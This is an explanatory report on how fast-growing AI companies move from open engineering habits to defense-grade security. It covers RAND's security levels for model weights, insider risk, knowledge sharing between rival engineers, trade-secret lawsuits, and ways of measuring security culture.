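# Moving fast-growing AI startups from open engineering culture to security culture

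## What must change when an AI startup adopts defense-grade security

Most companies that develop large AI models began as small research groups or software startups, and they kept their early working habits. Engineers could read nearly all of the company's code, chat channels were open to everyone, and new hires could start soon after an interview. These habits suit a firm of fifty people with little worth stealing. The leading AI companies now employ thousands and hold technology that foreign intelligence services want. They have begun to borrow practices from defense contractors and intelligence agencies, which limit what people can see according to their task and background. Their aim is defense-grade security, which means protection that can withstand well-resourced state attackers, including any insiders those attackers recruit.

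### What the company protects, and from whom

An AI company's most valuable single object is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, uses this saving to explain why weights attract thieves. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, however, which helps the defender because copying them takes time and leaves traces.

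Training methods lack that protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the earlier one, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model he trains afterwards, if he has the computers and engineers to use it. Some of the most important methods fit into a few sentences, and participants in the workshop behind the report thought that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

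The company also needs to protect its plans, such as release dates, chip orders and negotiating positions, and the data that customers send it.

Possible thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services, and include the company's own employees. Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access causes harm, whether deliberately, under pressure or by mistake. RAND's catalog of 38 ways to reach the model weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked such human intelligence work as the highest-priority threat. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. The allegation has not been tried, but researchers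 cited by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* saw it as a reason to tighten controls on employee access.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation, and it matches each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it.

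| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their means for one operation | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Least privilege, a second proof of identity at login, basic training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, regular training for all staff, outside reviews |
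| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Fewer people with access to weights, approval by several people, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure | Hardware limits on data output, a ban on unauthorized devices, occasional integrity tests of employees |
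| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and defense-grade security begins at SL4. The threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Even SL2 requires more than some laboratories have done. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

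RAND offered the levels as benchmarks and said they were not meant to be a complete standard. They rest on expert judgment about which measures would stop which attackers. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

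Later documents use the RAND scale differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for training methods, so that a company could choose level four for its weights and level two for its methods if it judged the weights the more likely target. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow it name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and explain how their measures meet that goal. The chapter cites the RAND report as an example of relevant guidance, but its main commitments don't prescribe a RAND level.

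Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the top security level, for a nonprofit task force. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. Its acknowledgments include the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, with the caution that a listing does not imply endorsement.

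### Startup habits and their counterparts

Many startups keep most of their projects in a single code repository, or monorepo, that most engineers can read. An engineer who traces a bug into another team's code can quickly propose a fix, and new hires can learn the system by reading it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree that this openness is useful, since improvements to training often have to be widely accessible within research teams before anyone can build on them. But it also means that a disloyal engineer, or an outsider with one stolen account, can get access to nearly everything. NDTV reported that anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects.

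A startup adopting defense-grade security must apply least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its present task requires. RAND places this rule among the basic measures at SL1. Engineers can no longer search a neighboring project's code for a useful function. They must request access and give a reason, and the access expires when the task ends. Work close to the weights changes more. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits interactive coding there, so researchers can no longer try one line after another on the model. Every program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. Experiments that need more freedom move to another part of the same closed network.

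Company-wide chat makes conversations visible to all staff, as a monorepo does with code. A question can reach someone who has already solved the problem, and teams doing the same work find out early. A need-to-know rule ends much of this by limiting information to people whose work requires it, whatever their rank. In the phased approach of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, teams keep sensitive research to themselves at the second level, and the company sets up formal compartments with access lists, code words and separate confidentiality agreements at the third. Staff notice that channels have disappeared, and they learn to check whether a colleague belongs to a project before mentioning it. At OpenAI, where the practice is reportedly called tenting, only approved staff could discuss the model o1 during its development, and only in some parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI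 усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*.

With self-service access, an engineer who finds a broken system at two in the morning can give herself the rights to repair it. Under two-person authorization, she cannot complete sensitive actions without a second person's approval, so she has to wake someone. Thiergart and colleagues require this approval for critical operations on protected models. The text they build on, from the US standards agency NIST, advises organizations to consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of delay in emergencies. Under RAND's SL5, the engineer may have to leave the system down, because the benchmark bars outside devices from the isolated network even for debugging a critical failure.

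Fast hiring and light vetting go together. Specialists are scarce, and a company that makes an offer within a week will hire some whom a slower rival would lose. The faster company tests whether the candidate can do the work, perhaps calls a reference, and hands over a laptop. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five tiers of sensitivity, with baseline checks at the bottom and, near the top, interviews with both the candidate and the references. Checks would continue after hiring, and the most trusted employees would accept the closest monitoring and restrictions on what they do after they leave. Only they could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state or needs the government's help.

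Startups also let people work anywhere, on any device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues withdraw this freedom by degrees:

- At level three, personal devices and memory sticks disappear from AI research, and desks in sensitive areas must be clear.
- At level four, outside devices stay out of secure areas, remote work happens only at approved fixed addresses, and staff report certain relationships, submit publications for review and follow strict rules on foreign travel.
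- At level five, remote work on protected methods ends, and the benchmark includes living quarters on site.

Experts disagreed about these upper levels. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth their cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential. Advocates and critics of restrictions that slow research generally agreed that the restrictions were very disruptive and that they met a security need. They disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the disruption.

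### Two illustrations: growth and access

*Illustration 1. Newcomers in a firm that doubles.* A firm starts the year with 1,000 employees, loses 10% of them and ends the year with 2,000. Since 900 of the original staff remain, 1,100 people, or 55%, are newcomers. The firm has hired about 21 people a week, each of whom needs vetting, a briefing and a decision about access. If it doubles again and loses 10% of both old and new staff, 810 of the original employees will remain among 4,000, about one in five. New employees learn much of what counts as normal by watching the people around them, and in this firm most of those people are also new. Growth therefore weakens both the old habits of openness and any security habits the firm taught a year earlier.

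The risk of a compromise grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, whether through recruitment, coercion or a hijacked account. This figure is invented for illustration. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* people is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 86% for 2,000 people and about 10% for 100.

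Assuming independence ignores causes that affect many people at once. A single recruiter may approach a whole circle of friends, a layoff may embitter a department, and one flaw in a common laptop may expose everyone who uses it. If each person's risk stays at 0.1% a year, these shared causes make both a year with no cases and a year with several more likely than the formula implies. The greater chance of several cases matters for two-person authorization. Under independence, the chance that two given approvers are both compromised in the same year is one in a million, but it may be far higher if they share a friend, a grievance or a laptop model.

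The calculation also holds each person's risk constant when the group shrinks. A smaller group is easier to vet and watch, but an attacker who knows that only 100 people have access will concentrate on them. If that raised each person's risk twentyfold, to 2%, the chance of at least one case would be back at about 87%.

RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should be authorized to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the conflict with software that lets researchers use the weights without being able to copy them.

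### Controls and culture

A company can install controls such as access lists, locked doors and approval software by a set date. Security culture consists of the shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how people treat security when no one is checking, and surveys capture only its surface. Installed controls protect little when an approver clicks "yes" without reading the request, an employee holds a secure door open for a colleague with full hands, or a team moves its notes to a private account because the approved tool is slow.

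Security designers use mechanisms where they can, so that security depends less on people's habits. RAND's SL3 calls for software to enforce policies in place of manual compliance. Thiergart and colleagues address the habit of politely holding doors for others with a vestibule that has two interlocking doors and sensors to detect a second person. This approach can do much to protect weights, which stay on a few machines, but it works less well for training methods, which researchers carry in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations, conference talks and social contacts among the major risks, and argue that technical controls alone cannot address them.

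Insider threat programs depend on culture too. The NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce points to evidence that lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with coworkers often precede some types of insider crime. Teammates are well placed to notice these signs, but they will probably speak up only if they expect the company to treat the person fairly. The same text recommends combining technical monitoring with personnel records, warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns, and calls for lawyers to help keep the monitoring legal.

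## Why engineers share information across companies, and what it costs

Access lists and compartments limit what an employee can learn at work, but they do little to limit what she tells a friend at a rival company. Engineers in Silicon Valley have long treated such conversations as an ordinary part of the job. A company that wants to restrict them should first work out what it gains from them, because it may learn from its rivals in the same conversations that leak its secrets.

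### Favors between rival steel mills

In the classic study of this exchange, *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American steel mini-mills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He chose the four largest producers, six others at random, and Quanex, which interviewees had described as unusual. All ten of the other firms said that they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors, but Quanex did not.

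An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference, who might work for a competitor. The person he called refused if the answer seemed vital to his own firm, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed able to return the favor one day. Nobody kept count of favors, though engineers who received help felt a strong obligation to repay it. Some firms also trained a rival's workers free of charge.

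Von Hippel could not check these accounts, which managers gave mostly by telephone, but he trusted them because the firms independently described very similar behavior in detail. An earlier version, *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986), adds a significance test. If only half of all mini-mills traded, a result this lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a hundred samples. However, he picked four of the ten firms for their size, which weakens the test. In his pilot interviews in other industries, trading was widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered-metal parts. Nobody can therefore assume that AI engineers trade information as steel engineers did.

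### When a favor pays

To explain the pattern, von Hippel used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round although both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. Let *R* be the profit a firm earns from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and let Δ*R* be the extra profit from keeping the partner out. Two firms each start with one piece that the other lacks. The first firm's profit then depends on both choices:

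| | Partner shares | Partner keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 2*R* | *R* |
| Firm keeps its secret | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

If both share, each earns 2*R*, and if both stay silent, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. Regular trading therefore pays when

*R* > Δ*R*.

Von Hippel argued that most know-how passes this test because it is not vital and any competent firm could work it out with some time and money. One aerospace engineer, struggling to make a part from a new composite material, got the answer from a colleague at a rival firm. Without that help, his firm would have kept scrapping many parts until it found the solution.

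Δ*R* can be large, however, even for a modest invention. One mini-mill earned an extra $140 a ton for several years because it alone could roll a certain shape. For comparison, a ton of wire rod, a typical mini-mill product, cost about $284 to make in 1981. The mill apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department. Δ*R* also changes with time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel's team that they stopped trading relevant information before an important government contract was awarded and resumed afterwards.

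By the same reasoning, an AI engineer who tells a rival how to fix a common fault in a chip cluster probably does her employer little harm, but sharing a training method that gives the company a lead of several months would harm it. In the weeks before a model's release, sharing even a small detail about it may do harm.

If the person asking works for a foreign intelligence service and will return nothing, the firm ends up in the upper right cell of the table, with *R* instead of the *R* + Δ*R* it would have had by staying silent. It loses Δ*R* even if the know-how took little effort to share. Regular traders soon stop helping a partner who never repays them, but an agent may need only one answer. The damage can also exceed Δ*R*, since a state can pass a method on to several companies at once.

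An engineer seldom knows which kind of asker she faces. Let *p* be the share of askers who are agents, let *L* be the loss from answering one of them, and assume that everyone else repays in full. Answering then pays on average if

(1 − *p*)(*R* − Δ*R*) > *pL*.

If *R* is 100, Δ*R* is 20 and *p* is 1% (all invented values), answering is worthwhile as long as *L* is below 7,920, or about 79 times *R*. A tip about a faulty chip cluster is unlikely to do that much harm, but sharing a method that improves every later model might. A few agents among many honest askers therefore don't make it unwise to share small fixes, but they do strengthen the case for keeping the most valuable methods secret.

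The mini-mill engineers protected themselves by judging from a caller's questions how expert he was and what he might offer later. A technically trained agent could pass that test. He could even return the favor with one AI company's secrets to get another's, because, as von Hippel noted, a trader can pass on know-how that it got from somebody else. The engineer's interests may also differ from her employer's, since she may gain a friend or a future job from a conversation that harms the company.

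### Job mobility in Silicon Valley

Engineers who change employers take far more knowledge with them than they could share in a phone call. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology firms around Boston. In her account, Californian engineers moved often between firms and exchanged information with competitors, while the large Boston computer makers kept work in house and prized loyalty and secrecy. Both regions struggled in the 1980s, and Silicon Valley recovered much better. Saxenian attributed this largely to its open networks, but a comparison of two regions cannot separate the effects of culture from those of products, customers and sources of capital.

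The legal scholar Ronald Gilson proposed in 1999 that the difference in culture came from the law. California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival, whereas Massachusetts enforced them. Gilson argued that although each employer would like to keep its own staff, all of them gain when none can, because knowledge then spreads through the region.

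Later statistical work supports part of this argument. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law played a role. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that after Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, its inventors changed employers less often than inventors in states that still did not enforce them. Both studies counted job moves but did not measure how much useful knowledge moved with the people or what their former employers lost.

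California law still allows engineers to move between rival companies. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is not illegal in the state. But employees who take confidential documents with them and use them at the new employer may be breaking the law.

### Job changes and interviews in the trade-secret suits

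Some AI companies accuse departing staff of taking confidential information with them. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that one of the company's first twenty or so engineers copied confidential files to a personal system in July 2025 and resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. He had worked on components across all of xAI's technology. xAI says he admitted the copying in writing with his lawyer present. Its listed precautions include background checks, security training with a test for staff who handle sensitive data, and an outside audit standard. None of these limits what a trusted early engineer can access, and they did not prevent the alleged copying.

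The judge found enough evidence for a temporary order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which she signed that September, required the engineer to hand over his devices for examination. It also barred him from generative AI work for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. So a Californian employer can sometimes delay a move to a rival, but only with evidence that the employee took files. The order did not decide whether the engineer was liable. His lawyer feared that complying with parts of the order could incriminate him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

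xAI had less success against OpenAI itself. The same judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 because, in the words quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), it did not "point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. She dismissed an amended version for good in June. Asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Nor had xAI shown that the engineer disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

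Job interviews are also central to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), which concerns consumer hardware rather than AI models. Apple alleges that OpenAI told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring prototypes and design files to their interviews, and that OpenAI's chief hardware officer asked for "actual parts". It also alleges that he and his colleagues gave new hires an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", on security procedures for departing employees. Apple has a mature need-to-know culture and has kept secrets far longer than any AI startup. If its account is right, it still lost secrets through employees who were about to leave.

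OpenAI denies the allegations and says that Apple is trying to keep employees from leaving by treating ordinary interviews as theft. At a hearing on October 14, 2026, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and agreed to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination. It also accused an employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Neither side's claims have been tested at trial.

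Lawsuits are a poor measure of how much information leaks, because copied files leave records an employer can take to court, while an idea an engineer remembers leaves almost none. Even a company that can prove copying may struggle to show that a rival used what it received. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls whether the rival used the information one of the hardest questions in such cases, and the court never reached that question in xAI's suit against OpenAI.

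### Cafes, parties and anonymous interviews

Evidence about casual leaks is weaker. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies for an inquiry coordinated with the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. His brother and co-investigator, Edouard, recounted a story about a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled his lab's work. That reasoning was poor, because a thief who wants to keep stealing has good reason to hide what he took.

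Gladstone protected its sources by not saying which laboratory had which problem, so no company could answer a specific charge. The newspaper got the story about the security official at third hand or worse. People who agree to talk to investigators may be unusually worried about security, and the newspaper did not say how many described the same thing. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views, Google DeepMind replied only in general terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

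The interviews are good evidence that some staff at some leading laboratories worked carelessly in 2024. Later reporting makes the point about cafes more plausible. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, OpenAI has since warned its staff about eavesdroppers there. The interviews cannot show how common such habits were, and they give little support to Edouard Harris's much larger claim that others steal American AI work "on a routine basis". A conviction, such as that of a former Google engineer in January 2026, is better evidence for that claim, though a single case cannot show how often theft happens.

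The case against parties rests mainly on expert opinion, such as the warning from RAND's workshop. The same worry applies to houses shared by employees of rival companies, where a housemate may overhear a work call every evening. Parties and shared houses are harder to judge than cafes because they also produce the friendships that favors depend on, whereas an engineer gets nothing in return from an eavesdropper at the next table.

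### Which exchanges a company could stop

Some leaks bring a company nothing in return, and it can stop them without losing anything useful. It can forbid sensitive work in cafes, block the copying of files to personal accounts and collect laptops on an employee's last day. In the dispute with Apple, these measures would address the most serious claims without restricting employees' freedom to change jobs. Apple's own lawyer told the judge that OpenAI had only a few "bad apples", not 400.

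A company cannot stop engineers from changing jobs, and because it also hires from rivals, it would not want job changes to end everywhere. But it can reduce the information each person takes along. An engineer who has seen one compartment can describe only that compartment to her next employer, while xAI's early engineer knew parts of the whole system. The company can also tell staff which subjects to avoid in interviews elsewhere, and tell its own recruiters not to ask about them.

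Favors between engineers need looser rules. In the steel industry, they worked because a knowledgeable engineer could decide on the spot whether to help, within general guidelines from management. If every answer required a manager's approval, most of the small, useful ones would disappear. A company could keep most of the benefit by closing only a short list of subjects, such as training methods and unreleased models. It could lengthen the list before a release, much as aerospace engineers stopped sharing information before a contract. It can apply the same list to conference talks and delay a paper until the method no longer gives it a lead. Engineers should remain free to share warnings about hazards, since von Hippel counted safety information among the things that rivals can gain by sharing widely.

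A company that shares less information should expect to receive less. "If they don't let us in we won't let them in," the steelmaker Chaparral told von Hippel about plant visits. The loss is smallest for a firm that is far ahead, because its rivals have little to teach it. Quanex gave that reason for not trading information, but some other steelmakers thought it had more to learn than it believed.

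## How security culture is defined and measured

A company that forbids its engineers to discuss a short list of subjects with outsiders has to trust them to comply, even at dinner with a friend from a rival firm. Managers cannot monitor those conversations as they would check a lock, so to find out whether habits are changing, they need a definition of security culture based on things they can observe. Nuclear engineers were the first to work on this problem.

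### From Chernobyl to information security

A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its review of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Others in the industry soon adopted the term, though its meaning remained open to interpretation. The group therefore defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

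The group foresaw that every plant would claim to work this way already. Since nobody can observe attitudes directly, it looked for their visible results. An inspector can check whether staff follow a procedure when they know a quicker method, and whether they report errors that did no apparent harm. Plant records show how many work orders are pending and how long safety systems have been out of service. The group added that good practices are not enough if staff carry them out mechanically. It offered its questions as an aid to self-examination, not as a yes-or-no checklist.

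Governments later extended the idea from accidents to theft and sabotage. In 2005 they agreed to amend the main treaty on protecting nuclear material to make security culture an obligation. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008) gave them a common model. It has 30 characteristics and 120 indicators, according to *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024). The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* combines surveys with interviews, document reviews and observation to check a site against the model.

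Safety and security place different demands on staff because security involves adversaries who study the defenses. A nuclear plant that discovers a faulty valve should warn every other plant, but a company that discovers a gap in its defenses may have to hide it from most of its own staff until it is fixed. An AI company can therefore copy the nuclear industry's method of judging attitudes by their visible results, but it can adopt the industry's openness about problems only within limits.

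Information security specialists took up the subject of security culture around 2000. According to *Information security culture* (Da Veiga, Martins and Eloff, 2007), an industry association called the Information Security Forum saw that incidents kept occurring although companies had good evidence on how to reduce them, and suspected that culture was the missing part. Early definitions stressed compliance with policy. *For What Technology Can't Fix* (Huang and Pearlson, 2019) argues that employees should also help protect the company when no policy tells them to.

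### Three levels of culture at one door

The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see and hear. Stated values are the principles members give when asked to explain themselves. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so familiar that members rarely mention them.

An engineer holds a badge-controlled office door for a stranger carrying two coffees. The badge reader, the sign that forbids people to follow others in, and her polite gesture are all artifacts. The stated value appears in the security policy, and she would probably endorse it if asked. But at the door she acts on the assumptions that a man who has reached the fourth floor works there and that asking to see his badge would insult him.

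In Schein's account, such assumptions are lessons that a group learned while solving its problems and then taught to newcomers. When this company had fifty employees, everyone at the door worked there, so holding it open was harmless. Later hires copied what they saw, and the assumption persisted after it stopped being reasonable. The belief that colleagues should be able to read all code may persist in the same way.

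Each level needs its own method of study. An observer in the lobby can count how often people hold the door for others. A survey measures the stated value, and might find 95% support for the badge rule in a building that strangers enter every day. To learn about assumptions, a researcher can watch what happens after an employee shuts the door on a colleague. If teammates tease the employee about it for a week, they don't take the rule seriously, whatever they wrote in the survey. Researchers call what staff say about security at one moment the security climate, to distinguish it from the underlying culture.

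The vestibule in the draft SL5 standard would stop strangers at that entrance, but it would not change the assumption. The same engineer might still answer a stranger's technical question online because the stranger's profile shows the company's logo.

### How organizations handle bad news

Companies often learn of a security mistake from the person who made it or a colleague who saw it, so assumptions about bad news matter. *A typology of organisational cultures* (Westrum, 2004) distinguishes three types of organization by how information moves through them. In a *pathological* organization, leaders care most about personal power, and people hide bad news or use it against each other. In a *bureaucratic* organization, leaders care most about rules and departmental territory, and news travels through standard channels, where it may get stuck. In a *generative* organization, leaders care most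 about the mission, and staff get news to whoever needs it, through a back channel if necessary. Westrum's table, which Geraghty reprints in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*, lists messengers as "shot" in pathological organizations, neglected in bureaucratic ones and trained in generative ones.

Westrum also ranks responses to a warning sign, from suppression to inquiry. Suppose an engineer notices that a contractor's account still works a month after he left. Her manager could tell her to drop the matter, which would be suppression. He could close the account, a local fix, or have someone check the accounts of all former contractors, a global fix. He could also find out why nobody had told the access team that the contractor was leaving, which would be inquiry. Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts conducted an inquiry after doctors suspected errors in its prostate biopsies.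 An audit of 279 biopsies found 20 wrong diagnoses, and the hospital then announced an outside review of about 6,000 more and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

A need-to-know rule can clash with this ideal. Westrum relates that on September 11, 2001, New York police knew the north tower was about to collapse but failed to tell the firefighters inside. An AI company that divides its research into compartments risks similar failures, because an engineer who spots a weakness in one project may not know who works on another project with the same weakness. The company can reduce this risk by appointing a few people with access to every compartment and letting anyone report to them. These people can then warn other projects without revealing the research.

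The evidence that generative organizations perform better is suggestive. Westrum's best support comes from Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital units, in which nurses reported up to ten times as many errors under open supervisors as under authoritarian ones. He concedes that the open units may have reported a larger share of their errors. An early study linked cooperation in intensive care to lower mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm the link. He cites no comparable studies of security breaches, so a company that adopts his typology for security is applying a plausible idea from medicine and aviation.

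### From leaders' priorities to employees' behavior

Westrum traces an organization's type largely to its leaders' preoccupations. Huang and Pearlson fill in the steps between the leaders and an employee at her desk. Their model divides the beliefs that make up a security culture into three groups:

- *Leadership:* how high top managers rank security, whether they take part in it themselves, and how much they know about it.
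- *Groups:* what teams regard as normal, whether they build security into joint work, and whether departments cooperate.
- *Individuals:* whether employees know the policy and the threats, and whether they feel able to do something about them.

Managers influence these beliefs in six ways, including training, performance reviews and putting someone other than the chief information security officer (CISO) in charge of culture. Regulators, rival companies and society also influence them. The beliefs affect whether employees follow the rules of their own jobs and whether they do things nobody assigned to them, such as helping a colleague with a security question or speaking up about a danger. An AI company depends heavily on voluntary acts, such as an engineer mentioning that a recruiter seemed to know too much about her project, because access lists can't enforce them.

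Huang and Pearlson refined the model in focus groups with 60 executives, managers and researchers, then applied it to Liberty Mutual, an American insurer with more than 50,000 employees. Over six months they interviewed the CISO, members of his team and a few other staff. Interviewees described more reports of suspicious activity and fewer clicks on fake phishing emails. The case is a useful illustration because the company had used almost every lever in the model, but the study had no comparison company and relied heavily on people who ran the program. Huang and Pearlson also define security culture as the beliefs, values and attitudes that drive protective behavior, so beliefs that have no effect on behavior do not count as culture. Testing whether culture affects behavior requires measuring the two separately.

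### What the main questionnaires ask

The Information Security Culture Assessment (ISCA) began as a questionnaire by Martins and Eloff. Employees rate statements such as "Information security is necessary in my department" and "I feel safe in the environment I work in" on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They also answer yes-or-no questions about their knowledge and give their job level and department so that analysts can compare groups.

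Da Veiga, Martins and Eloff tested the questionnaire at a South African financial company, where 4,735 people replied. Of those who answered the knowledge questions, 95% knew that the company had a written security policy, but only 70% knew where to find a copy. The researchers used a statistical test to sort 42 statements about culture into groups that people tended to answer alike. Based on these groups, they replaced the original eight themes with six, such as governance and communication.

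They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the statements in a group. If the answers to *k* statements vary equally and their average correlation is *r*, then

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Alpha therefore rises with the number of statements. The largest group in the first analysis had 24 statements and an alpha of 0.96, while the smallest had three and an alpha of 0.68. The formula gives an average correlation of about 0.47 for the large group and 0.41 for the small one. The answers in the large group were only a little more closely related, so its high alpha comes mostly from having more statements.

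Survey answers can be consistent and still mislead. An employee who has never heard of industrial espionage may agree that the information she works with "is protected adequately", while a colleague who has read about state attackers disagrees. The first employee's answer raises the company's score. If the company then explains the threat to everyone, its score may fall as staff become more alert. Something similar may have happened at a children's hospital described in *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes*, where safety culture scores worsened in the first year of a program and improved later.

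*A Framework and Assessment Instrument for Information Security Culture* (Da Veiga and Eloff, 2010) sets out a broader approach. *Comparing the information security culture of employees*, by Da Veiga, reports on four rounds of the Information Security Culture Assessment (ISCA) over eight years.

The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q) examines individuals more than organizations. Its 63 statements, also rated on a five-point scale, cover seven areas, including passwords, mobile devices and incident reporting. Each topic within these areas has three statements, which measure what people know about a rule, what they think of it and what they say they do.

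*The Development of the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire*, by Parsons, McCormac and colleagues, reports the questionnaire's results for 500 Australian employees. Their attitudes toward security rules explained far more of the differences in their self-reported behavior than their knowledge of the rules did. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company that only circulates its policy will change behavior little. However, employees reported both their attitudes and their behavior in the same questionnaire, and anyone who wanted to look careful could have exaggerated both.

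The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body that advises on physical and personnel security, offers a free online tool consisting of a workshop and three staff surveys, according to WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority Releases Guidance on Fostering a Security Culture* (2025). In the workshop, senior managers agree on the style of security culture they have and the style they want. An organization can run the workshop and surveys in any order or leave some out. NPSA's *security culture survey tool*, a page on an earlier version, recommends using surveys to record a starting point and find the root causes of security concerns.

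The workshop suits an AI company better than a single scale on which a higher score is always preferable, because the company's leaders may want strict habits among people who handle model weights and looser ones in a team that publishes its work. The leaders still have to check the survey answers against what staff do.

### Whether scores predict behavior or incidents

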